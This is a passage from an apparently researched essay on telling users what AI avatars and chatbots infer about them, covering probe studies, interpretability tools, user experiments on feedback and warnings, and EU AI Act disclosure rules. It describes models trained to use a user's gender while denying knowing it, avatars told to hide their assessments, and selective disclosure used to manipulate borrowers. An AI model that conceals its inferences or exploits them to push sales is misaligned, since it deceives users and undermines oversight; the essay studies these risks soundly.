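Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another and the dashboard with controls for the third. Some hadn't known that a chatbot could form a model of its users. On average, participants rated their wish to see that model 6.11 out of 7, and eleven said they enjoyed the dashboard. Five found it uncomfortable to see what the system had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. The participants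 were mostly students and researchers who had volunteered to try a new interface, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how a bank's customers would react.

Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate and less when it wasn't. That is understandable, but an accurate picture of a user is a poor guide to whether the advice deserves trust. The lender's avatar could correctly conclude that a customer is short of money and offer her a bad loan because of it.

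### Invented users and real ones

In the user study, the dashboard's readings of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time after six turns of conversation, well below the 94 to 98 percent in the table. The team didn't ask participants about socioeconomic status, so it couldn't check the reading most relevant to a lender.

As with the detector of financial distress, the 78 percent average means little unless we know the make-up of the group. All 19 participants had a degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age band, and 11 were women. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered "adult woman with a college education" would have been right at least 82 percent of the time.

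Over all turns, including the early ones when the model had little information, its accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. With so few participants, a handful of people could account for much of that gap. But the gap matched what women told the interviewers, and one woman said she was "a little offended" at not being understood.

Invented users are easier to read partly because they were written to be. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) retested TalkTuner's data with a classifier that used only the frequency of words, word pairs and short runs of letters, with no access to any language model's activations. It was 98 percent accurate for age, 92 percent for gender, 97 percent for education and 96 percent for socioeconomic status, about the same as the probes. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy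 for the three attributes that could be compared fell to between 76 and 90 percent. The classifier had evidently learned some of GPT-3.5's writing habits along with the signs of age or class.

The probes' high scores don't establish that the model had inferred anything about its users, because a probe could score just as well by detecting words preserved in the activations. Chen and colleagues had argued against this explanation because accuracy rose in the later layers, which suggests the probes weren't simply detecting words in the raw text. Garg concludes only that these scores can't show whether the user model exists. The pushing experiments are better evidence because they changed the model's answers. But they show what the model does under a strong push, not how much it relies on the same direction in an ordinary conversation.

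Probes have done much worse on conversations that weren't written to reveal a trait. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports results on non-synthetic data for probes of users' demographic groups in two language models, Gemma and Llama. In Gemma's later layers, the probes beat simple guessing for most attributes, but their scores generally stayed below 0.3, where 1 is perfect and every group counts equally. A lender that wanted a reliable probe for whether a customer is short of money would need real conversations with customers whose finances it knew. Hiring actors to play worried borrowers would probably repeat TalkTuner's problem.

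### When a wrong reading is a true disclosure

One man in the study asked what to wear to a party, and the chatbot recommended dresses. The panel showed that the chatbot had inferred he was a woman. "Yeah, it thinks that I'm a female," he told the researchers. "It's actually suggesting dresses." The inference was wrong, but the panel had displayed it accurately, which explained the recommendation. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

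Accuracy tests check whether an inference is true of the user, but a disclosure also has to match what the system acted on. The car-loan customer might have $200,000 in savings and still be offered a seven-year loan because the avatar inferred that she was short of money. Telling her "the system concluded that you are short of money" would be accurate, even though the conclusion is wrong. A lender that disclosed only the inferences it had verified would hide the errors that customers most need to correct.

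The opposite failure is to report an inference that didn't affect the system's answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied two things in people's requests to a language model, the gender of the name at the end and whether the wording had features associated with one gender. Probes recovered the name's gender up to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But changing the name had no effect on the model's answers, while changing the wording did. A dashboard that displayed "the system has inferred your gender from your name" would have led users to look for bias in how the model responded to names rather than to wording.

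Telling these cases apart requires changing the supposed inference and checking whether the answer changes. TalkTuner lets users do this. One user asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants found that answers became longer or more detailed when they set their gender to male. These experiments amount to a rough use disclosure. They may exaggerate the effect of an inference, because pinning an attribute sets it to full confidence and the model's own confidence would usually have been lower. But they revealed biases that the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

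Researchers can also trace the path from an input to an output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the internal units that lead from a user's stated tastes, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, to a guess about the user's gender. The researchers call the task relatively contrived. They made the model fill in a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user, so it had to state a gender. A loan offer doesn't require the model to state what it inferred, and the customer may see the effect only in the number of years offered.

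### Why asking the avatar isn't enough

Asking the avatar what it had concluded about her would be much simpler for the customer, but the answer could be wrong, because a language model answers that question as it does any other, by generating plausible text. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard partly because earlier studies had found that models' explanations of their own output were often convincing but wrong.

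A model can even use a fact about the user while denying that it has it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that were each trained to answer first-person questions as though the user were of one particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly. When asked which range the user's daily iron requirement fell into, for example, a model had to choose between more than 15 milligrams and about 8, and the right choice depended on gender. The experiment shows that a model's denial is no evidence that it hasn't inferred something, though not that ordinary chatbots, which don't get this training, conceal what they infer. A company could produce a similar result by instructing its avatar never to discuss its assessment of a customer.

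Even without such training, asking a model what it believes about a user works less well than reading those beliefs from its activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, where they trained programs called decoders to do the reading. The decoders also predicted how the model's behaviour would change when the team edited its activations. To show why this matters, the team describes a model that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's fears.

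The gap between activations and answers is especially large for tone of voice. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering, so that only the delivery differed. In all four models they tested, probes identified the style 82 to 85 percent of the time from the layers that process sound, when guessing would have been right 14 percent of the time. Three of the models could also describe the tone in words, and their descriptions were right only 20, 23 and 54 percent of the time. One of them, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in every style, including when the speaker was laughing. (The probes identified a manner of speaking here, which may differ from what the speaker felt.)

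Similarly, in the earlier test of image models on synthetic portraits, the models' internal probabilities agreed with experts better than their written answers did. A customer who asked the avatar "How do I sound to you?" could therefore get an answer based mostly on her words, even if the system had much better information about her voice.

That doesn't mean the avatar had concluded she was sad and hidden it. Whisper, one of the four models, only transcribes speech, yet probes identified the speaking style from its activations 83 percent of the time. Nobody would say that a transcription program had formed a view of the speaker's mood. In such a case, a lender that told the customer "the system has concluded that you are sad" would be disclosing an inference made by its own probe rather than by the avatar.

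Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether four speech models used the voice to tell questions from statements, and one emotion from another, when the words gave no help. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, the correct category was readable in the late layers of the language model. In seven of the eleven, the model's answers still reflected the voice less than they reflected a written note stating the tone. Editing the activations shifted the answers in the predicted direction, so the models could act on the information. But the edits pushed answers generally towards one category instead of selectively correcting the wrong ones.

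Recordings of the same words in different voices also suggest a way to make a use disclosure without reading any activations. The lender could take the customer's "okay", replace her flat voice with a neutral one and rerun the conversation many times with each version. If the flat voice produces the seven-year offer much more often, her tone affected the offer. Current models vary widely in their sensitivity to such a change. Qwen2-Audio gave the same description of tone in all seven styles for 31 percent of the sentences, while Qwen2.5-Omni did so for fewer than 1 percent. For an end-to-end avatar, use disclosure may therefore be easier than content disclosure, because this test does not require anyone to name the conclusion behind the offer.

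### Turning activations into sentences

A linear probe takes very little compute to run, but it can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. A lender with probes for mood and age would not detect that its model had inferred that a customer was recently divorced. This also limits category disclosure, because a company using an end-to-end model can list only the kinds of inference it has tested for.

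Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, and could in principle reveal inferences nobody had anticipated. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Someone could ask such an oracle "What is the user's gender?" or, presumably, "Does the user seem short of money?" without building a new probe for each question. When the team tested an oracle on the models trained to use the user's gender but deny knowing it, a single question recovered the hidden gender more often than the earlier tools for inspecting activations had.

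An oracle answers in a plain sentence that doesn't show how certain the answer is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes the developers of one oracle as saying that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". TalkTuner's panel at least showed a percentage. A customer who read "the system believes you are in debt" could not tell whether the oracle was confident or guessing, and the avatar's own inference could also be wrong.

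Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another tool, which explains a model's activations without needing a question. It consists of two models trained together. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. An explanation scores better when the reconstruction is closer, so training favours text that preserves the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the explanations mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context.

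An explanation can be false even when the reconstruction is good. One explanation wrongly stated that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone with the transcript can catch that error, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across explanations and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them. A content disclosure is usually a single statement about one person, and these explanations are least reliable for that use.

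The explanations also take a lot of computation, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. If the loan conversation ran to 2,000 tokens and each explanation to 300, explaining one activation per token would take 600,000 tokens. The lender could realistically examine a few moments, such as the one just before the avatar changed its offer, but hardly every conversation in full.

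Researchers are making such tools more dependable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) describes a system that first reconstructs the text an activation came from. A separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction, so a person can inspect it and see where an answer came from. The method recovered the gist of a text up to 17 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and its details up to 9 points more often. Anthropic's researchers are also refining a simpler tool that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that filters out spurious entries, though the results are preliminary.

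In the most recent assessment from a major laboratory, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer.

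Anthropic built those monitors to catch dangerous behaviour by its models, where a false alarm wastes some of a researcher's time. The lender would be telling customers what its avatar had inferred about them, and a false statement could embarrass a customer or lead her to correct an inference the avatar never made. For now, a company that wants to make reliable content disclosures would do better to build an avatar that writes down its conclusions, and to test whether its replies depend on anything in the customer's face or voice that those conclusions leave out.

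### What outsiders can work out

Hiding a user model gives less protection than it seems to, which weakens the argument a company might make that secrecy protects the customer's privacy as well as the company's methods. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that remember a user and deal with other people and businesses on that user's behalf. It found that an outside party could use an assistant's behaviour alone to recover part of what the assistant had retained about its user. This worked on commercial memory services as well as in benchmark tests. Some defences left much of the information recoverable, and stronger ones made the assistant less useful to its owner.

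If the car-loan customer sent such an assistant to negotiate for her, its choices might reveal things about her to the lender that she had never agreed to share. She would find this hard to prevent if the assistant's maker had never shown her what the assistant had inferred.

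## What happens when people are told what was inferred

Suppose the lender's avatar does record its conclusions, and the lender shows the customer one of them during the call: "The system has concluded that you are hesitant." She might understand the avatar better and find its sales pitch easier to resist. She might also start to feel more hesitant, or wish that nobody had drawn the conclusion. Researchers have studied each of these effects, but not with avatars. Their studies used written messages, text chatbots, political advertisements, and devices that measure heart rate or sweat, so applying the results to avatars takes some guesswork.

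### Explaining how a reading came about

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Users write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a gauge fills and turns green for positive text, or empties and turns red for negative text. The program adds up scores for up to 600 different words. Those scores come from 6,249 short entries by 164 people who rated their own moods, but the program accounted for only a quarter of the variation in mood in entries it hadn't seen, and its estimates were off by an average of 16 points out of 100.

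The E-meter's gauge alone is a content disclosure. A second version adds an explanation by colouring each word by its score, which reveals nearly everything the program does.

In interviews with students, the colours often helped them understand the program. Only half of those who saw just the gauge understood roughly how it worked. One, who was thinking aloud while typing, suspected that it was responding to "tone in my voice". A student who saw the colours could tell that the program had scored a sentence about a best friend's arrest wrongly because it had counted "best friend" as positive and had not counted what happened to the friend. But the colours confused a student who assumed the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words. Some words count for much more than others, so a single "angry" can cancel out several mildly positive words.

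Springer and Whittaker then had 41 people use one version or the other online and rate its accuracy from 1 to 7. The ratings fitted this formula:

rated accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*m* − 1.41*w* + 1.06*mw*

Here *m* is the gap between how positive users thought their writing was and how positive they thought the meter had judged it. The variable *w* is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the others.

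| Gap between the user's view and the meter's | Rated accuracy with the gauge only | Rated accuracy with coloured words |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

People who agreed with the meter's rating thought less of the meter when they could see how it had marked their words, because they noticed mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter had marked "thrilled" as very positive. In *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter account of the same experiment, another complains, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." People whom the meter had badly misjudged thought better of it when they could see the marked words, because they could at least tell that it was analysing what they had written.

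The researchers count higher ratings as a benefit of explanation and lower ones as a drawback, but for calibrated trust the reverse is closer to the truth. A program that misses by 16 points doesn't deserve 7 out of 7, so the users who marked it down had learned something true. The users it had misjudged became more forgiving of a reading they had good reason to reject. With only 41 people, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that an explanation will help users catch errors, since it can also make an error seem reasonable.

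People want less explanation than they expect to. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use two versions of a program that analysed their writing. One showed only a gauge, and the other also coloured the words. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half preferred it and half preferred the gauge alone. Thirteen said the colours were distracting, although a standard questionnaire found no difference in mental workload. About a quarter of those who chose the gauge believed that it took the context of their writing into account. Neither version did, because both ran the same program, but hiding the details made the gauge version seem more capable.

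An explanation based on a voice would be harder to check than one that colours words in a text. Anyone can see that "not thrilled" isn't positive. If the lender told its customer that it had inferred hesitation from her flat voice and a pause of 2.1 seconds, she could recognise the signals but would have little idea how often they indicate hesitation.

### Why a warning may not weaken the pitch

Customers who know what an avatar is doing might resist it. The simplest disclosure is that they are dealing with an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested that kind of label on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others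 that it was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who the author was.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 94.6 percent of readers who got the AI label believed it, support rose about as much among labelled readers as among those who got no label, with a difference of 0.11 points. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by at most 1.7 points, or less than a fifth. Older readers were the one exception among the groups examined. They responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human.

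Other experiments have found that people do think less of a message labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed that an AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably reflect how much the messages persuade them. A customer could therefore think less of the avatar and still take the loan.

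Telling people that someone has tailored a message to them is closer to what the lender would have to disclose. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) recruited people who scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait. Each participant rated the persuasiveness of 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model had classified ten as matching the participant's personality and five as not matching. Five of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up that participants had to click to close. The final version warned that the advertisement seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting.

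| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching ads, on a five-point scale | Reduction when a warning appeared | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

The best estimates suggest that most of the advantage survived the warning, but Carrella and colleagues' conclusion that the warning made no practical difference is a little too strong. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero, when the whole advantage they hoped to remove was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. The last study's results are compatible with a warning that removed as much as two-thirds of the advantage. All these results are ratings of persuasiveness, so they don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's opinion.

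Warnings seem to have a similar weakness in conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. Warning labels changed what people thought of the AI, but not how much it influenced them.

Being aware of an influence might not weaken it, for several reasons. A warning about the source doesn't refute the argument. The seven-year loan really does cost $112 less a month, whoever points it out and for whatever reason. A warning can also sound like a recommendation. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them, and a lender could easily word its disclosure to encourage this ("We chose this offer with your situation in mind"). Even a customer who wants to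 correct for the avatar's influence may not know how much to correct. Carrella and colleagues compare their result to the "continued-influence effect", in which people keep relying on information after accepting that it was wrong.

Awareness can still help. In the companion-app experiments, curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they noticed a manipulative intent. Carrella and colleagues cite a study in which telling people about their own personality made them better at spotting advertisements aimed at it. That is a form of content disclosure, but the study didn't test whether people found the advertisements less persuasive once they had spotted them.

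None of these warnings showed people what they would have seen without the targeting. A use disclosure in the car-loan case would do so by putting the five-year loan back on the screen beside the seven-year one, with about $5,900 of interest under the first and $8,400 under the second. The customer would only have to compare two loans, without working out how the avatar had influenced her or resisting its warmth. This seems more promising than a general warning, but it needs its own experiment.

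### When a reading changes the feeling

A customer who is told that she is hesitant may consider whether she is, and the message can affect her answer. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 64 people got feedback from a sensor that measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. The researchers presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without any interpretation. This framing significantly affected what people thought they felt.

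Participants described ways of testing the system's readings but still deferred to them. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had special access to their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such systems to measure their emotional experiences objectively, which skin conductance can't do.

People can trust a reading just as much when it has no basis. Springer and Whittaker cite an earlier experiment in which users rated entirely random output as moderately accurate. They also quote a user of KnowMe, a program that infers personality from social media posts, who deferred to its assessment, saying "that's who the system says I am".

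Research on bodily feedback supports this. *In Sync* found that people's reports of stress followed their heart rates more closely when they were shown the readings. The effect seemed stronger when the instructions linked heart rate to stress, though the difference was only marginally significant. The feedback may have made people more aware of their bodies, or they may have repeated what they saw on the screen. If the second explanation is right, a company that checked its stress detector by asking users who had already seen the result would largely be checking the detector against itself.

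*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, found that feedback implying strong arousal tended to intensify emotions, whatever the emotion was. This was true of fast heartbeats, rising skin conductance and spoken comments that someone was becoming more aroused. An avatar could make such comments in any conversation.

False feedback can also affect how people see others. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, participants rated neutral faces as more emotionally intense when they were given false information about their own heart rate. Only about eleven people took part, so this is at most a reason to test whether a customer who believes she is agitated would see more emotion in the avatar's face.

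Knowing that a sensor is measuring them may itself affect how people feel. In a randomised trial reported in *The impact of wearing a heart rate monitoring wristband*, museum visitors who wore the wristband reported more pleasant emotions and did better on a memory test. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the device itself or the visitors' knowledge that they were being measured. If it was the knowledge, even telling people that an avatar is sensing them could slightly change the state it is trying to infer.

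In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, people who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch. But readings worse than they felt sometimes worried them. Better readings cheered some people up, while a few felt that their bad mood had been dismissed. For *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), researchers showed people an emotional analysis of the messages they wrote in online discussions, and 58.3 percent appreciated it. Others doubted its accuracy, partly because it labelled messages about grim topics as negative regardless of how the writer felt.

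These results suggest that the customer is the best person to correct only some of the avatar's inferences. If it labels her "short of money", she can check her bank balance, which the label doesn't change. But she is a less independent judge of whether she is "hesitant" once she has read the word. A lender that wants an independent correction should ask how she feels about the loan before showing her the avatar's guess.

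A dishonest lender could use disclosure as a sales technique. Its avatar might tell a customer, "You sound excited about this car", and the remark could make her more excited, whether or not the system had inferred that she was. If the lender disclosed only flattering or encouraging inferences and withheld its inference that she was short of money, the disclosures would work against her even if they were all true.

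### Who gets the conclusion

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool called the Reflective Layer to study how people react to inferences about themselves (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*). The tool extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and has a language model propose conclusions that go beyond those facts. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions that her fever has returned and offers to finish some work that night. The tool infers, with 78 percent confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and links the inference to the messages it is based on.

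Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their own results and then rated about twelve inferences each, 215 in all. They picked half of these, and the tool added the ones it ranked as most sensitive. On five-point scales, participants averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for feeling upset, and about 4 for comfort with the inferences. One compared the experience to reading a journal. TalkTuner's users had also mostly liked seeing their user models.

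The averages don't show that 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People rated their comfort at 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them, but only 1.74 for those that did. When the tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected anyone to reach it from what she had typed.

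That matters for avatars because people remember typing, but a customer who glances at a price for four-tenths of a second hasn't decided to share anything and may not know she glanced. Inferences from faces and voices are therefore likely to surprise people more often than inferences from chats, and an avatar's user may be less amused than these 18 people were.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences because they were inaccurate, and with another 15 even though they were accurate. The two kinds of discomfort call for different controls. People wanted to correct or delete the inaccurate inferences, but often wanted to limit who could see the accurate ones or how they could be used. Some also wanted inferences to expire, so that a conclusion drawn from one request wouldn't stay in their profile permanently.

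Monteiro and colleagues found that who received an inference mattered more than anything else they asked about access. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when other companies' software used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return. However, the questions paired each recipient with a different purpose, so the purpose may explain the gap as much as the recipient does.

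The lender's customer can't make that distinction. The company that runs the avatar also sells the loan, so it combines the recipient people minded least with a purpose they disliked. One participant found visible advertisements less intrusive than a system that quietly changes how it talks to you, adding, "I think that's when it gets creepy." An avatar that warms its voice when it detects the customer's hesitation is such a system.

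The study's participants were young, familiar with AI and willing to explore their own data, and the tool's inferences weren't necessarily ones that ChatGPT makes. The study is better evidence of what people object to than of how many would object.

People sound warier when they only imagine having their emotions inferred. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed 13 American social media users about hypothetical emotion recognition on the platforms they used. Several disliked the idea more if the technology was accurate. "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it," one said. Another feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which young people who trusted the system would learn from it what to feel.

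The interviewees wanted to know what a company had concluded about them and what it would do with the conclusion. They also wanted to know early enough to delete posts or leave the platform. One was content for the algorithm to remain secret as long as its purpose and output were public. Disclosure wouldn't necessarily put them at ease. One expected to remain uncomfortable, though less so, and another pointed out that a company's explanation might not be true. So if customers say in a survey that they are uneasy after a disclosure, that doesn't show the disclosure failed, because they may have learned something they had reason to dislike.

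### When and how to tell people

A lender that decides to disclose still has to choose a format. It could post a notice before the conversation, keep an icon on the screen during the analysis, show conclusions as the avatar draws them, or answer when the customer asks.

| Format | What it can tell the customer | Closest evidence above | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | That the system makes inferences, and which kinds | Labels and warnings on written messages | She may have forgotten it by the time of the offer |
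| Icon | That analysis is running now | None | It can't convey a particular conclusion |
| Live display | The current conclusion | The E-meter and bodily feedback | It can distract her and change how she feels or behaves |
| Answer on request | The conclusion, the signals behind it and what it changed | E-meter interviews and the Reflective Layer | She has to know that there is something to ask about |

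An opening notice is the only one of these that reaches the customer while she can still avoid the camera. But the experiments on labels give little reason to expect the notice to protect her from persuasion ten minutes later. An icon could remind her that the analysis is still running, and could go dark if she switched the analysis off, but she would have to know what the icon meant.

A live display gives her the most information but also has the most side effects. She would have to watch it while listening to the avatar and thinking about the loan. It would also change how she behaves. Seventeen of the 41 people who tried the E-meter online said they had changed their writing to influence it, and a customer might likewise learn to sound doubtful in the hope of a better rate. That could be a sensible defence, but it would make the avatar's readings less reliable.

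Showing the customer every inference could also cause notice fatigue, in which people see so many notices that they stop reading them. An avatar that updated its conclusions every ten seconds would produce 60 notices in a ten-minute call. Monteiro and colleagues raise the same concern about software that acts for its users. Their participants wanted to approve each action, but constant permission requests could become unmanageable. The lender could interrupt her only when an inference changes something that matters, such as the length of the loan, and keep the rest in a log she can open.

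Answers on request can help, but people need an opening notice to know there is something to ask about. Half of the students interviewed about the E-meter saw only the gauge while writing and could then press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" This spared them the distraction of an explanation as they wrote, and the colours it used cleared up some of their confusion. But the researchers had put the button in front of them. Few viewers of the responsive film suspected that anything was reacting to their faces, and people in that position wouldn't think to ask. The customer therefore needs the notice before she signs.

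Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback and adding detail when users want it. This is sensible, but they count hiding possible errors among the advantages of simple feedback. Hiding errors may make a program more pleasant to use, but a borrower needs to see them to correct them. In *What Are You Hiding?* they go further and suggest that a system could explain itself only when it detects that its output has surprised the user. The explanations would then go mainly to people like those the E-meter had misjudged, who became more forgiving of it once they saw the coloured words. An avatar would also have to infer surprise from the customer's face or voice, making another inference about her to decide whether to tell her about the others.

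## What European law requires to be disclosed

Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition on people in the European Union have had to tell them so. Article 50(3) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes this duty and requires little more. If the lender offered its car loans in the EU, it would have to tell the customer that software was reading her emotions, but not that the software had found her hesitant or had changed her offer.

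She could find out more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but perhaps only after she had signed. The AI Act's disclosure rules apply only to avatars that meet its definitions, and some avatars that adapt to their users may not.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of this definition. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Neither version binds anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

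The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts the face, voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and typing rhythm among these characteristics. Data can be biometric under the Act even if the company doesn't use it to identify anyone. The GDPR's definition is narrower and covers only data that allows or confirms a person's unique identification.

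The phrase "emotions or intentions" is broad too. It includes satisfaction and amusement, and a company can't escape the definition by calling an emotion an "attitude". Intentions matter particularly in sales, since "about to sign" describes an intention. The definition covers both identifying an emotion, which means matching a face or voice to a pattern that someone programmed in advance, and inferring one, which means working it out by other means, such as machine learning.

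The examples in the table come from the draft and from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025.

| What the software does | Emotion recognition? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from a caller's voice whether she is angry | Yes | It infers an emotion from biometric data |
| Infers emotion from typed text | No | The text is not biometric data |
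| Infers emotion from the way someone types | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Counts how often a news presenter smiles | No | It only detects a visible expression |
| Concludes that a person is happy | Yes | It goes from the expression to an emotion |
| Detects a drowsy driver | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers students' interest and attention | Yes | The Commission treats this as inferring emotion |

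The exclusion for text is harder to apply to an avatar, because its user speaks. Software has to process her voice to produce a transcript, but the transcript records what she said, not how she said it. An avatar that estimates mood from the transcript alone is therefore probably outside the definition, although the Commission's examples cover only written text. If so, Article 50(3) wouldn't entitle her to a notice that software was analysing her words, even though they can be better evidence of her feelings than the pitch of her voice.

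A company with an end-to-end model would find it difficult to rely on this exclusion. Such a model processes words and tone together, so the company would have to show that tone played no part in the inference.

The Act distinguishes a smile from happiness, which matches the distinction between a signal and an inference. The lender could record that the customer was silent for 2.1 seconds without engaging in emotion recognition, but recording that she was hesitant would count. The Act excludes tiredness from emotion recognition, however, even when software infers it. An avatar that waited until a customer was tired before making its offer might therefore need no emotion-recognition notice.

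The Commission's examples on attention are less clear-cut. It does not treat a system as emotion recognition if it notices when a driver loses focus through drowsiness or a sudden health problem, or if it tracks where a student is looking during an exam. It does include software that infers whether students are interested and attentive. The most sensible reading is that "she looked away for four seconds" is a signal, while "she has lost interest" is an inference about an emotion.

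The examples of emotion recognition do not include an avatar that merely mirrors its user. If the avatar measures the corners of her mouth and moves its own to match, it has detected a visible expression without inferring anything. The same applies to copying her head movements, even though a virtual agent that did this was more persuasive in Bailenson and Yee's experiment. If the avatar looks concerned because software has classified her voice as worried, it is using emotion recognition. Google's affective dialog seems to be emotion recognition too, since Google has described it as an attempt to understand users' emotional expressions.

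Purpose is the hardest element to apply. The European Commission says an AI companion could count as emotion recognition if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. But a lender's system might learn what to say after a customer glances at the price without ever labelling the customer's mood, and the lender could say the system's purpose was to sell loans. A regulator would have a good argument against this if the system predicted whether each customer was inclined to sign, because that is close to inferring an intention. The argument would be weaker if the system had learned only which sentence works after which glance.

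Article 50(3) also covers biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories, such as age or gender, on the basis of their biometric data. If the lender put the customer in a "short of money" group because of her voice, it would probably need to give notice, even though being short of money is neither an emotion nor an intention. The Act exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but an avatar can sell a loan without guessing at anyone's finances.

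### What Article 50(3) requires

The duty to inform falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), an organisation can be a deployer without having technical control of the system, so a lender that rents an avatar is responsible even if it can't inspect the model. A lender outside the EU has the same duty if it expects people in the EU to use the avatar's output.

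The company that supplies the avatar, called the provider, has a separate duty under Article 50(1) to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Nuance Labs' promise that users will always know they are talking to an AI corresponds to this duty. Keeping that promise would not meet the duty in Article 50(3), which has no exception for obvious cases and exempts only systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

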